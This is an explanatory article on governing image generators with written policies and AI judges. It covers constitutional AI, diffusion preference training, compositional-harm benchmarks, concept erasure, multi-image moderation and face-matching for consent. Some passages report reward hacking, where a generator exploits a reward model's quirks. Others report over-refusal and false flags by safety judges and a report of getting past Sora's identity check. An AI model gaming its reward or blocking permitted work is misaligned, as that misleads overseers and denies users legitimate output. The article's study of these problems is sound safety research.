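# Writing principles for AI image generation when the harm is visual

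## Written principles, image generators and the models that judge images

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Companies that offer image generators have to decide which pictures to allow, and they can write these decisions as rules in ordinary language, such as "no sexual images of real people" or "no graphic gore." These rules are called written principles, and the set that applies to a particular product or audience is its policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT and the company's other products. Human reviewers could not check every picture against a policy, so developers use a second AI model for much of the checking. Some also use that model's judgments to train the generator.

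The method began with chatbots, where the request, the answer and the rule are all text. In image generation, the request and the rule are still text, but the answer is an image.

### The constitutional loop for text

Developers had usually made chatbots less harmful by paying people to compare pairs of answers. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a scoring model on tens of thousands of these comparisons, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic instead had a language model compare answers for harmlessness, guided by a short list of principles they called a constitution. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

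The process starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, so it will go along with most requests. In one test, it is asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi and recommends an app. The researchers then tell it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be against the law. Next, they tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revision advises against the break-in. The revised answer has the same format as the original, so the cycle can be repeated. Bai and colleagues ran it four times on each of 182,831 prompts, most of them machine-written, and drew one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a language model on the revisions, meaning they trained it further on this smaller, chosen set of examples.

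In the AI feedback stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model receives both as a multiple-choice question together with a principle. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model's probabilities for the two options become the label, so the label reflects how close the choice was. A preference model learns to predict these labels. Reinforcement learning, which raises a numerical score by trial and error, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the preference model rates highly.

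Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harm labels, and it rarely evaded questions. The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the assistant began to scold or to repeat the same reassuring phrases in most of its replies.

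Two of their findings matter for applying the method to images. Using more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores of the revised answers, probably because the feedback model had already learned a usable idea of harm in training, and the principles mostly prompted it to apply that idea. Larger models were also better at picking the better answer in 438 test comparisons, so the method depends on a judge that is already competent.

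In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar loop without any training. A language model answers a question, rates its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and rewrites the answer if any rating falls below 3. Bell and colleagues conclude that language models are better at spotting violations in their answers than at avoiding them. That gap makes critique and revision worthwhile. Whether a similar gap exists for pictures depends on what the judge can detect in them.

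### How a generator makes a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, give a plain account of the procedure. During training, a program takes a real picture, $x_0$, and adds a little noise at a time until, after $T$ steps, almost nothing but static remains. A neural network receives a partly ruined version and its caption, and learns to predict the noise that the program added. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure static and applies the network again and again. At each step it samples a slightly cleaner picture from

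$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

where $x_t$ is the current noisy picture, $c$ is the prompt, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt influences every step, so the static gradually resolves into something that fits it. Some systems, such as Stable Diffusion, do all this on a compressed version of the picture to save computation.

No step in this procedure produces a written description of what the picture will contain. If the result is objectionable, it is hard to tell whether an early or a late step caused it. Lamba and colleagues point out the same difficulty in training.

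Some current generators are autoregressive instead and work more like a chatbot. They predict a sequence of visual tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into a picture. NVIDIA's image model in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) works this way, as does the image generation that OpenAI (2025) built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model. *Argus-Unified* (2026) describes hybrid designs that use autoregression for text and diffusion for images. Diffusion remains the dominant approach to making pictures from text, according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026).

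### Why pictures need a separate judge

Unlike a chatbot, which can critique its own answers, an ordinary diffusion model takes in noise and a prompt and returns pixels, so it cannot answer questions about the images it makes. A developer who wants those images evaluated has to use a vision-language model as a judge. This model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The developer can give it a policy and an image and ask whether the image breaks the policy, or give it two images and ask which is better.

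The division of labor is partly a historical accident. *UniGRPO* (2026) recounts how autoregressive models came to dominate image understanding while diffusion models dominated image generation, with the two lines developing separately for a long time. Newer unified models do both. In *UniRect-CoT* (2026), such a model uses its own understanding of images to correct the picture during denoising. Ordinary diffusion models cannot read their own output, but this is becoming less true of image generators in general. A unified model still has to turn pixels into a statement about them, and its critique will miss any detail lost in that step.

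A chatbot can revise an answer by rewriting the offending sentence, and one rough equivalent for a picture is to rewrite the prompt and generate again. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, built a loop in which a vision-language model examines both the prompt and the picture before revising the prompt. Earlier methods used a language model that rewrote the prompt without access to the picture. Jeon and colleagues argue that this let some unsafe pictures through and changed prompts that were already safe. They report that their method gives safer results that still match what the user wanted.

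### Training on preferences

The judge's verdicts can also change the generator itself. The raw material is the preference pair: two images for one prompt, one of them marked as preferred. In the classic recipe, a developer trains a reward model $r$ that gives each image a score, so that

$$r(x^+, c) > r(x^-, c)$$

where $x^+$ is the preferred image, $x^-$ the other one, and $c$ the prompt. The developer then trains the generator to produce images with higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization leaves out the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, and Diffusion-DPO adapts that shortcut to diffusion models. Either way, the training can only pass on what the preferences contain. Lamba and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which a generator comes to exploit quirks of the reward model and gets high scores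 for images that are no better.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) extended AI feedback from text to images. It trained Stable Diffusion to follow unusual prompts in which one of 45 animals was riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture in a sentence, and a second program scored how closely the description matched the prompt. That score was the reward. After training, the pictures matched their prompts much better, including prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", on which the original model had failed every time. The improvement extended to animals and activities outside the training set.

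The experiment had nothing to do with harm, but Black and colleagues note that any question could replace "what is happening in this image?", so a question about a policy could too. However, a detail earns reward only if it is "legible to the VLM" (the vision-language model). Nearly all the pictures also drifted toward a cartoon style that nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest that drawings of animals doing chores may outnumber photographs in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognize cartoons more easily, but they did not test which explanation is right. If LLaVA was the cause, the training had pushed the generator toward images that the judge recognizes easily, and a safety judge with weak spots could skew a generator in the same way.

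### Where a principle can act

A developer can apply a written principle to the request, to the finished image, or to the generator's weights.

A classifier or language model can check the prompt before an image is generated, and block or rewrite it. This takes little compute, but the check is based only on the words. Checking the finished image takes more compute, because the image must be generated even if it is then discarded, but the judge can examine what the user would see. A judge or classifier that blocks requests or images is called a guardrail. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes checks on prompts and on images as the most common defenses in deployed systems.

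Changing the generator's weights makes it less likely to produce the unwanted picture at all, which matters most when anyone can download the model and switch the guardrails off. The written principle works indirectly here. It is used to judge which images are bad, and training on those judgments shifts the weights. But *Disciplined Diffusion* reports that methods for erasing a concept from a model often remove it incompletely, and that aggressive erasure frequently damages the model's ability to draw unrelated, safe things.

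Some techniques fall in between. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) also lists filtering the training data, which shapes the weights from the start, and guidance during generation, which steers denoising away from unwanted content without changing the weights.

### Measuring how well a judge works

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 images, 50 of which break the policy. It flags 60, of which 40 are violations and 20 are harmless. It misses the other 10 violations.

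Precision is the share of flagged images that really are violations: 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge catches: 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. A judge that flagged all 1,000 images would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. Their ordinary average is above 0.5, but the F1 score is about 0.1.

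Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. The judge in the example is right about 970 of the 1,000 images, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 950. F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, while a developer may care far more about one than the other. Missing a sexual image of a child is much worse than blocking a harmless landscape. Still, wrongly flagging the 20 harmless images is a problem too. Blocking a request or image that the policy allows is called over-refusal, and at 4 billion images a week, the same error rate would mean 80 million wrongly blocked.

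### Four meanings of "not expressible in text"

People who doubt that written rules can govern pictures often say that some visual harms cannot be put into words. This claim can mean several things, which call for different remedies.

An image can be harmful even when the prompt does not mention the harm. A kitchen shop asks for "a toddler helping with the housework", and in the picture the child is lifting a bottle of drain cleaner to its lips. Checking the request would not catch this, because the request is harmless, but a rule against the picture is still easy to write. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) covers a closely related problem called compositional harm, in which elements that are safe alone become unsafe through their combination or arrangement.

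In other cases, words name the harm clearly but do not settle which borderline images count. For example, a policy forbids "graphic injury", and a scout leader wants a first-aid poster that shows a deep cut on a hand. People who all understand the phrase may still disagree about how deep the cut can be or how much blood is too much, and a longer definition tends to add new words with borderline cases of their own.

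Whether an image is harmful sometimes depends on an outside fact, meaning one that isn't visible in the image. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a friend asleep on a sofa with her mouth open and asks the generator to turn it into a birthday card. The card is harmless if she agreed to the joke but may humiliate her if she didn't, and the pixels are the same in both cases. A model that is given only the image therefore can't apply a rule against embarrassing pictures of people without their consent, however accurately it identifies what the image shows.

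Finally, the deciding detail may be easy to see but hard to describe. An advertiser asks for "a gray-haired man in a blue suit recommending vitamins", and the man in the picture looks exactly like a well-known newsreader. Viewers recognize him at once, but few could write a description that fits only his face. A rule can name the newsreader, but to apply it, the judge must have learned from pictures what he looks like.

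Being impossible to prompt for is slightly different from any of these. Black and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion to produce images with small or large file sizes. Captions rarely mention file size, so a prompt cannot control it, but it is easy to name and measure, and training on that measurement worked. A generator can therefore learn a property that users cannot request, if something can score it reliably.

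The central question is which of the four kinds of case can be handled with written principles and AI feedback. For each kind, this depends on whether a judge with a written policy can reach the right verdict, and whether training on its verdicts can change what the generator draws.

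## Identifying harm that comes from how a picture is composed

The simplest policy for pictures is a list of forbidden things, such as nudity, gore and hate symbols, that a filter can check for. Such a list misses compositional harm because nothing on the list appears in the picture. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* gives the example of a picture of a child in an arcade, which can look like underage gambling. A policy that banned children or arcades would also block school portraits and pictures of pinball machines. The developer wants to forbid showing the child gambling, which is a relation between the child and the machine.

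Listing bad combinations does not work much better. A thousand everyday concepts form 499,500 pairs, almost all of them harmless, and many different pairs can express the same harmful theme. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that "kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer" both show underage drinking, and that there is no well-established list of risky combinations. A new meme can also turn a harmless pair into an insult. A written principle such as "no minors drinking alcohol" covers both prompts and many others, but the judge then has to recognize the theme in whatever form it takes.

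### A benchmark of risky pairs

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* defines the problem formally. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be two visual concepts, and let $G(v_1 \oplus v_2)$ be the picture that a generator makes when a user asks for both. $\mathcal{F}$ is an ideal safety test that agrees with platform policies and human judgment, and equals 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. A compositional harm satisfies

$$\mathcal{F}(v_1) = 1, \quad \mathcal{F}(v_2) = 1, \quad \mathcal{F}(G(v_1 \oplus v_2)) = 0$$

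The last condition applies to the finished picture, so a risky prompt is not a violation in itself. Both concepts must also appear in the picture. If the generator leaves out the arcade, or draws something unsafe that is unrelated to the pair, the result does not count.

The researchers built a benchmark on this definition and named it TwoHamsters, because hamsters are solitary and fight when they share a cage. They drew risk categories from earlier benchmarks and from the policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta. A language model proposed risky pairs while role-playing people of different ages, occupations, faiths and races, and the researchers kept 51. Another language model wrote about 100,000 prompts, which automatic screening cut to about 20,000. Of the final prompts, 5,851 include a risky pair and 11,702 include one concept alone. Most of the others test harmless combinations,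 or the merging or editing of images.

Three expert annotators checked the pictures. Their agreement was 0.73 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators always agree.

### Why better drawing looks like worse safety

The benchmark's raw defense rate is the share of risky prompts that do not end in a violation. On this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model, looks far safer than FLUX.1, a much stronger one, scoring 58.54 percent against 1.57 percent.

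However, Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws both concepts for only about 486 of every 1,000 risky prompts. About 415 of those pictures are unsafe and 71 are safe. It leaves out at least one concept for the other 514 prompts, and each of these failures counts as a successful defense in the raw rate. FLUX.1 draws both concepts for about 994 of every 1,000 prompts, and about 984 of those pictures are unsafe.

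The conditional defense rate looks only at pictures that contain both concepts. It is 71 out of 486 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 14.67 percent before rounding, and 0.93 percent for FLUX.1. The two rates are linked by

$$1 - \text{raw rate} = \text{share with both concepts} \times (1 - \text{conditional rate})$$

A generator can therefore raise its raw rate simply by drawing badly.

| System and task | Both concepts drawn | Raw defense rate | Conditional defense rate |
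|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 58.54% | 14.67% |
| SDXL | 76.78% | 28.45% | 6.81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43% | 9.45% | 3.09% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 1.57% | 0.93% |
| GPT-image-2, from a prompt | 87.75% | 15.95% | 4.22% |
| GPT-image-2, merging two images | 86.48% | 33.20% | 22.76% |
| GPT-image-2, editing one image | 41.19% | 69.89% | 26.90% |

The conditional rate also falls as models improve, though by much less. One possible reason is that the check for "both concepts drawn" doesn't cover how the concepts relate. The prompts describe an interaction, and a weak model may draw a child and an arcade machine without showing the child playing.

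FLUX.1's own figures should carry less weight because the researchers used the model to screen the prompts. They discarded prompts for which its picture did not match the requested pair, and annotators then checked its pictures for the intended harm, so a near-total failure was almost guaranteed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was not used in the screening and shows nearly the same pattern.

OpenAI's GPT-image-2 did somewhat better when it started from existing images. Its raw rate of almost 70 percent for editing is misleading, because it combined the two concepts in only 41 percent of cases. The conditional rate, however, doesn't reflect refusals. A refused request produces no picture, so it improves the raw rate but leaves the conditional rate unchanged. Both rates therefore matter for a commercial service with a filter in front of the generator.

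### Testing the labels

All these rates assume that the 51 combinations are harmful, but some are open to dispute, such as "Meteor & Earth", "Garbage & City" and "Flame & Notre-Dame de Paris". A picture of the cathedral on fire could illustrate a history of the 2019 blaze, and a meteor approaching Earth would suit an astronomy lesson. Even the child in the arcade would be an ordinary sight in many places. A generator that draws these things gets a worse score, whether or not any real policy forbids them.

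The researchers annotated the images themselves, each viewing about 20,000 as thumbnails in batches. In a second round, they gave the risky images to LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model for safety checks, along with the supposed harm and the group it targets. They rechecked images for which the model's verdict was unclear or differed from theirs. Telling the model which harm to look for makes it more likely to find that harm. The agreement of 0.73 shows that three people who had worked on the categories applied them fairly consistently, but not that the public would agree.

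A broader group of raters can disagree a great deal. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 generated images for harm, and agreement was only 0.24. The gap between 0.24 and 0.73 exaggerates the contrast, because they deliberately favored images that had divided earlier raters and used a different statistic. In most demographic groups, members agreed with one another only about as much as with outsiders, so splitting the raters by background did not remove the disagreement.

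Their comments help explain why. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 5,372 of them. For a picture made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters chose "violent" as a reason for harm and four chose "not harmful". One rater pointed out that people without the explanation would take the paint for blood, and a judge that receives only the picture doesn't have the explanation either.

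An automatic evaluator called MCCU-ViT, which the TwoHamsters researchers had trained on their own benchmark, produced the scores for the main results. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with expert ratings on 500 images from the benchmark, but 0.49 on 500 images from HarmfulCmb, a collection by Nie and colleagues with combinations that were not in its training data. The scores therefore account for about 69 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings on the benchmark images and 24 percent on the HarmfulCmb images.

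The training data may also allow a shortcut. The benchmark's risky examples contain both concepts of a pair, while its single-concept examples are safe. An evaluator could do well by learning that the two together always mean harm, and would then flag a child who was only walking past an arcade. If MCCU-ViT relies on this shortcut, it would produce low conditional rates almost automatically. The moderate correlation on new combinations suggests that it also learned something more general. It identifies individual concepts with over 98 percent accuracy, so the finding that poor drawing inflates the raw rate is much better supported than the exact conditional rates.

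### What existing filters catch

The researchers next mixed FLUX.1's unsafe pictures with safe ones and ran eight existing filters on them. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter caught none of the violations, and a detector for explicit images caught 0.6 percent. These filters detect things like bare skin, which most of the pictures do not contain. LLaVA-Guard, this time without hints, caught 47 percent, and the best image filter, Q16, caught 53 percent.

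A filter that checks only the prompt had a recall of 83 percent. Combining it with Q16 raised recall to 92 percent, with a precision of 97 percent. But about 92 percent of the test pictures were violations, so a filter that flagged everything would have had a precision of 92 percent. The combined filter flagged about 35 percent of the safe pictures, as calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy. LLaVA-Guard flagged about 1 percent. The combined filter would be unusable in a product where almost all requests are harmless.

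Training on the benchmark raised one detector's recall from 21 to 91 percent, and a second's from 25 to 85 percent, when the test contained new prompts for familiar pairs. When the researchers held out half the pairs from training, recall on those pairs was 68 percent for the first detector and 70 percent for the second. Both had partly memorized the pairs, but they still caught far more unseen pairs than they had before training. Some of what they learned therefore carries over, though not enough for a filter that has to handle combinations nobody has listed.

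### The limits of concept erasure

Developers can also try to remove a harmful concept from the generator itself. This method, called concept erasure, suits content that no user should be able to generate, such as a particular hate symbol. For compositional harm, erasure has to stop the model from producing the combination while leaving it able to produce each part.

Nie and colleagues designed a method for this called COGFD. One language model writes out combinations that share a theme, and a second checks its work. The method then adjusts the generator to reduce

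$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

where $m$ is the unwanted combination, $c_i$ are its parts, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. $D$ measures how far the edited model's noise predictions for a prompt have moved from those of the original model. Lowering $L$ pushes the predictions for "kids drink wine" away from the original while holding those for "kids" and "wine" in place. COGFD compares only the early denoising steps, in which the large shapes of a picture form. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that erased pairings of an object with a painting style, the score for how well pictures matched the erased combination fell from 33.1 to 22.4. The score for the separate parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8.

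On TwoHamsters the gains were smaller. The test covered nine methods applied to SDXL and used the ten pairs with the most prompts. COGFD raised the raw defense rate from 23 to 38 percent, but the conditional rate only from 6 to 12 percent. It also lowered the model's success rate at drawing unrelated concepts from 89 to 74 percent. No method raised the conditional rate above 15 percent. Most of the methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which may partly explain the poor results.

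Erasure can also damage a model's ability to arrange a scene. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 17 variants of erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, all aimed at nudity, and then asked for harmless scenes such as a green banana and a brown dog. On average, scores fell by 41 percent for putting objects in the right place and by 29 percent for giving them the right colors. One method, EraseDiff, removed all the nudity in the test but lowered the model's overall composition score by 84 percent. Komaei Koma and colleagues point out that a model that produced only black images would get a perfect score for erasure, which is the same flaw as in the raw defense rate. Another method, ACE, removed 99.5 percent of the nudity without lowering the average composition score, although its score for spatial layout still fell by 31 percent.

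Smaller side effects are common even when the target is a single object. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "car" left "red car" intact and that erasing "red car" affected pictures of a red bus. An erased object's properties can also transfer to nearby objects. In an example from *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026), the prompt is for a yellow car and a green tree, and an older method removes the car but makes the tree yellow. The paper's method avoids this by identifying which words belong to the erased object and protecting the other pairings of color and noun.

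Erasing several things at once creates another problem. The method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) removed Snoopy more thoroughly than an earlier method did and disturbed other characters less. But when it was used to remove Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, it removed Mickey less thoroughly than the earlier method did. A policy against compositional harm would require removing many combinations, often with shared parts.

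### Harm spread over several pictures

A harmful composition can span several pictures. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui et al., 2026) studies sets of images in which each image is harmless but the set suggests something like an illegal sale. A guardrail that checks pictures one at a time cannot catch this, because no single picture breaks the policy.

Lv and colleagues collected 1,434 unsafe sets, most of them machine-generated, and matched them with an equal number of safe ones. They used 287 sets of each kind to test three leading general models from spring 2026, four commercial moderation services, and MiShield, a smaller model they had trained on the rest of the collection.

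| Judge | Unsafe sets caught (recall) | Safe sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 33% |
| MiShield-8B | 92% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% |
| Tencent image moderation | 30% | 17% |
| Baidu image moderation | 22% | 3% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 16% | 3% |
| Alibaba image moderation | 10% | 5% |

The moderation services accept one image at a time, so the researchers pasted each set into a single picture for them. This put the services at a disadvantage, since the same format lowered Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 94 to 64 percent and GPT-5.4's from 76 to 59 percent. Even with the pasted images, both models caught about twice as many unsafe sets as the best service.

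The three general models had an advantage because they helped label the data. When all three gave the same answer for a set, that answer became its automatic label. Human annotators also reviewed the sets, but a mistake shared by all three models could still have put a wrong label in the test, which would make the models look better than they are. MiShield had a different advantage, because it was trained on sets from the same source as the test.

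MiShield was trained on short written analyses that name the important objects, state how they relate across the images, and then draw a conclusion. It sometimes connected innocent details into a story about illegal trade, and it mistook one unsafe set, with pills and a digital scale, for candy packaging. GPT-5.4 also misread a harmless set, mistaking hobbyists trading collectibles for a criminal deal because the pictures showed tickets, cash and handwritten notes. A judge that looks for hidden relations will sometimes find ones that are not there, and this can produce many false alarms, as Claude's 33 percent rate shows.

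### Writing the harm as a relation

If the harm lies in a relation, a policy can describe that relation directly. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) does this for hateful stereotypes. Its system stores harmful patterns in a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and the links between them. Each pattern has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as a religious group, "near" and a weapon. The graph covers 49 concepts, mostly groups of people, and pairs each with a neutral term. It contains 31 patterns. The researchers wrote seven by hand and extracted the other 24 from collections of hate speech.

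TIDIER first checks the prompt. It replaces slurs with neutral terms, then looks for the stored patterns and rewrites the whole relation when it finds one. It doesn't change a prompt just for mentioning a group, so "a Muslim architect" stays the same. A final check catches prompts whose general meaning is close to a harmful concept.

The system can also step in while the generator is working. Near the end of denoising, at step 46 of 50, it turns the unfinished picture into a list of numbers, $v_t$, that represents its content. It then computes a safety margin

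$$m(t) = \max_c \langle v_t, \mu_c \rangle - \max_s \langle v_t, \nu_s \rangle$$

where each $\mu_c$ represents a harmful concept, each $\nu_s$ represents a safe one, and the angle brackets measure similarity. In practice, the harmful side of the comparison also includes evidence from the prompt and the graph. If the picture is too close to a harmful concept, TIDIER goes back to step 18 and continues from there with a repaired prompt. Checking earlier would save time, but harmful and harmless pictures are hard to tell apart until late in the process.

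On 1,000 test prompts, average image toxicity fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.31 to 0.21 with SDXL. On prompts that were harmful but contained no slurs, adding the patterns to word matching raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.79. A language model that rewrote prompts freely lowered prompt toxicity more than TIDIER did, but it needlessly changed 82 percent of the harmless prompts about identity groups, compared with 11 or 12 percent for TIDIER.

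LlavaGuard, which detected only 47 percent of the violations from TwoHamsters, produced these toxicity scores. Three other evaluators ranked the methods they compared in much the same order, which supports the claim that TIDIER reduces harm. The size of the reduction is less certain, because LlavaGuard misses many compositional harms and so will miss some of those that remain.

The system also depends heavily on the contents of its graph. When Kaippilly Mana and colleagues removed half of the stored slurs and patterns, the F1 score for explicit hate fell only from 0.91 to 0.88, but the score for implicit hate fell from 0.81 to 0.58. A separate component looks for harmful concepts that the graph lacks, and it responded to 79 percent of prompts about concepts that the researchers had withheld. People must approve each addition before it takes effect.

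They also have to decide what a harmless version would look like. In one example, Kaippilly Mana and colleagues repair a prompt that places a Muslim near explosives by changing it to "a Muslim person walking through an airport." But the other benchmark, TwoHamsters, treats "Muslim & Airplane" as hateful and includes it among its 51 unsafe pairs. If a plane is visible through the terminal window, the repaired picture contains that pair.

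## Handling likeness, consent and facts outside the picture

When a picture shows a child gambling, the child and the machine are both in the frame, and a better judge could learn to detect the relation between them. The rule "do not depict a real person without permission" is just as easy to write but much harder to apply. A realistic picture of a woman waiting for a bus may look the same whether the generator invented her or a neighbor uploaded her photograph, and whether she agreed to the picture or never heard of it.

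### Three questions in one rule

To apply the rule, someone has to find out whether the picture shows a real person, who it is, and whether that person agreed.

The best evidence that a person is real usually comes from the request. A user who uploads a photograph or types a full name probably has a real person in mind, and a user who asks for "a woman at a bus stop" probably doesn't. These signs aren't reliable, though. The uploaded photograph may be AI-generated, and a generator can reproduce a famous face that the user never mentioned, as with the newsreader in the vitamin advertisement. With about eight billion people alive, even an invented face will look like someone real.

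Identifying the person in an image requires a reference photograph already linked to a name. Without one, a judge can describe the face in detail but cannot tell whose it is.

Consent requires a record from the person depicted that covers the use in question. A man who lets his sister use his likeness on a birthday card has not agreed to appear in an advertisement for a hair-loss treatment. He can also change his mind, so a policy may forbid a file that it allowed the day before.

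Some policies avoid part of this work. A complete ban on depicting real people only requires the service to determine whether the person is real. An opt-out list requires the service to recognize the people on it, but the service can assume it may depict everyone else. A rule that depends on permission requires all three answers.

### Matching a face to a photograph

Software usually compares faces using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from photographs. The network is trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person. FaceNet, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin built at Google in 2015, learned from three photographs at a time: two of the same person and one of somebody else. Training moved the first two lists closer together and the third further away. The network learns to tell faces apart by features nobody has put into words,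 as the newsreader case requires.

If $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are the embeddings of two faces, a common test for a match is

$$\frac{f(a) \cdot f(b)}{\lVert f(a) \rVert \, \lVert f(b) \rVert} \geq \tau$$

The left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the threshold is too low, the system accepts strangers who look alike, and if it is too high, the system misses the right person in poor light, at an odd angle or ten years later. Drawings are harder to match, because a caricature that voters would easily recognize may have an embedding unlike that of any photograph of the politician.

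The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. A rate of one in a million is excellent for a single comparison. But suppose that a service has enrolled one million people and compares every new face with all of them. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the face of someone who never enrolled matches at least one of them is

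$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

so about 63 percent of pictures of unenrolled people would match someone. The size of the database matters as much as the quality of the software:

| People enrolled | Unenrolled faces that match someone, at a false-match rate of 1 in 1 million | At a rate of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
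| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | nearly 100% | 63% |

Even the 1 percent is a problem when real matches are rare. Suppose the service with one million people enrolled checks one million pictures, each with a single face, and 1,000 of them show an enrolled person. At the better false-match rate, it would wrongly flag about 9,900 of the rest. If it also caught all 1,000 real matches, about 9 percent of its flags would be correct. At the worse rate, it would wrongly flag about 631,000 pictures, and less than 0.2 percent of its flags would be correct.

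Real comparisons are not independent, because a person with common features may match a dozen lookalikes while someone with unusual features matches nobody. The share of pictures with at least one match would therefore probably be lower than 63 percent, though the average would still be one false match per picture. False matches may also be more common for some demographic groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition software in 2019 and found that many programs' false-match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more.

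All this favors small databases. A service that protects only a thousand politicians and actors would wrongly flag about one picture in a thousand at the ordinary rate. It could reduce false flags further by searching only when the prompt or an upload suggests a real person. Private people are harder to protect this way, because each would have to give the company a photograph of their face, and false matches would increase as more people did so.

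### Judges that decline to recognize people

AI companies have trained or told some vision-language models not to identify people by their faces, so such a model may not remove the need for the database, even though its training data include captioned photographs of many famous people. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify people. Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models in 2024 told them to respond as if they were completely face blind. Claude could discuss a person the user named, but it was not supposed to confirm that the face in the picture was theirs.

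These restrictions protect privacy by preventing people from photographing a stranger on a train and asking for a name. But a likeness judge has to confirm that a face belongs to a person named in a policy, which Claude's instructions ruled out. If a developer asks a model with these restrictions whether a picture shows the newsreader, the model may decline to answer, and a guardrail that treats the missing answer as "no violation found" will let the picture through.

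These examples are several years old and concern models that the public could use. A company can train an internal judge without the restriction, and that judge would probably recognize celebrities well. It would do much worse with the friend asleep on the sofa, who may not appear in the training data. It is more natural to have face-matching software identify the person and the vision-language model judge what the picture shows them doing.

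### Permission by enrollment

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 avoided much of the search by asking people to opt in. At launch, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), it blocked videos of real people unless they had enrolled through a feature called cameos, which OpenAI later renamed characters. To enroll, a user recorded a short video with audio in the app, which verified their identity and captured their appearance and voice. The user then chose who else could make videos with the character.

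A request for a character already specifies the person, so a service built like this can look up the permission. If it also checks the face, it can compare that face with one enrolled person's instead of a million, and a false-match rate of one in a million is then low enough to ignore. The service needs the difficult search only for people who are not enrolled and whom it has promised to block.

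The permission could also have limits. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that people could withdraw access at any time and see and delete any video with their character, including other users' drafts. A stricter setting limited major changes to the person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. Somebody has to decide what counts as embarrassing, so the last restriction brings back the problem of borderline cases, but at least the person depicted has asked for the rule.

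Enrollment is only as reliable as the check on who is enrolling. In October 2025 Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that it had got past Sora's identity check within a day using existing footage of well-known people. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but the weakness is plausible because hours of video of any celebrity are available online.

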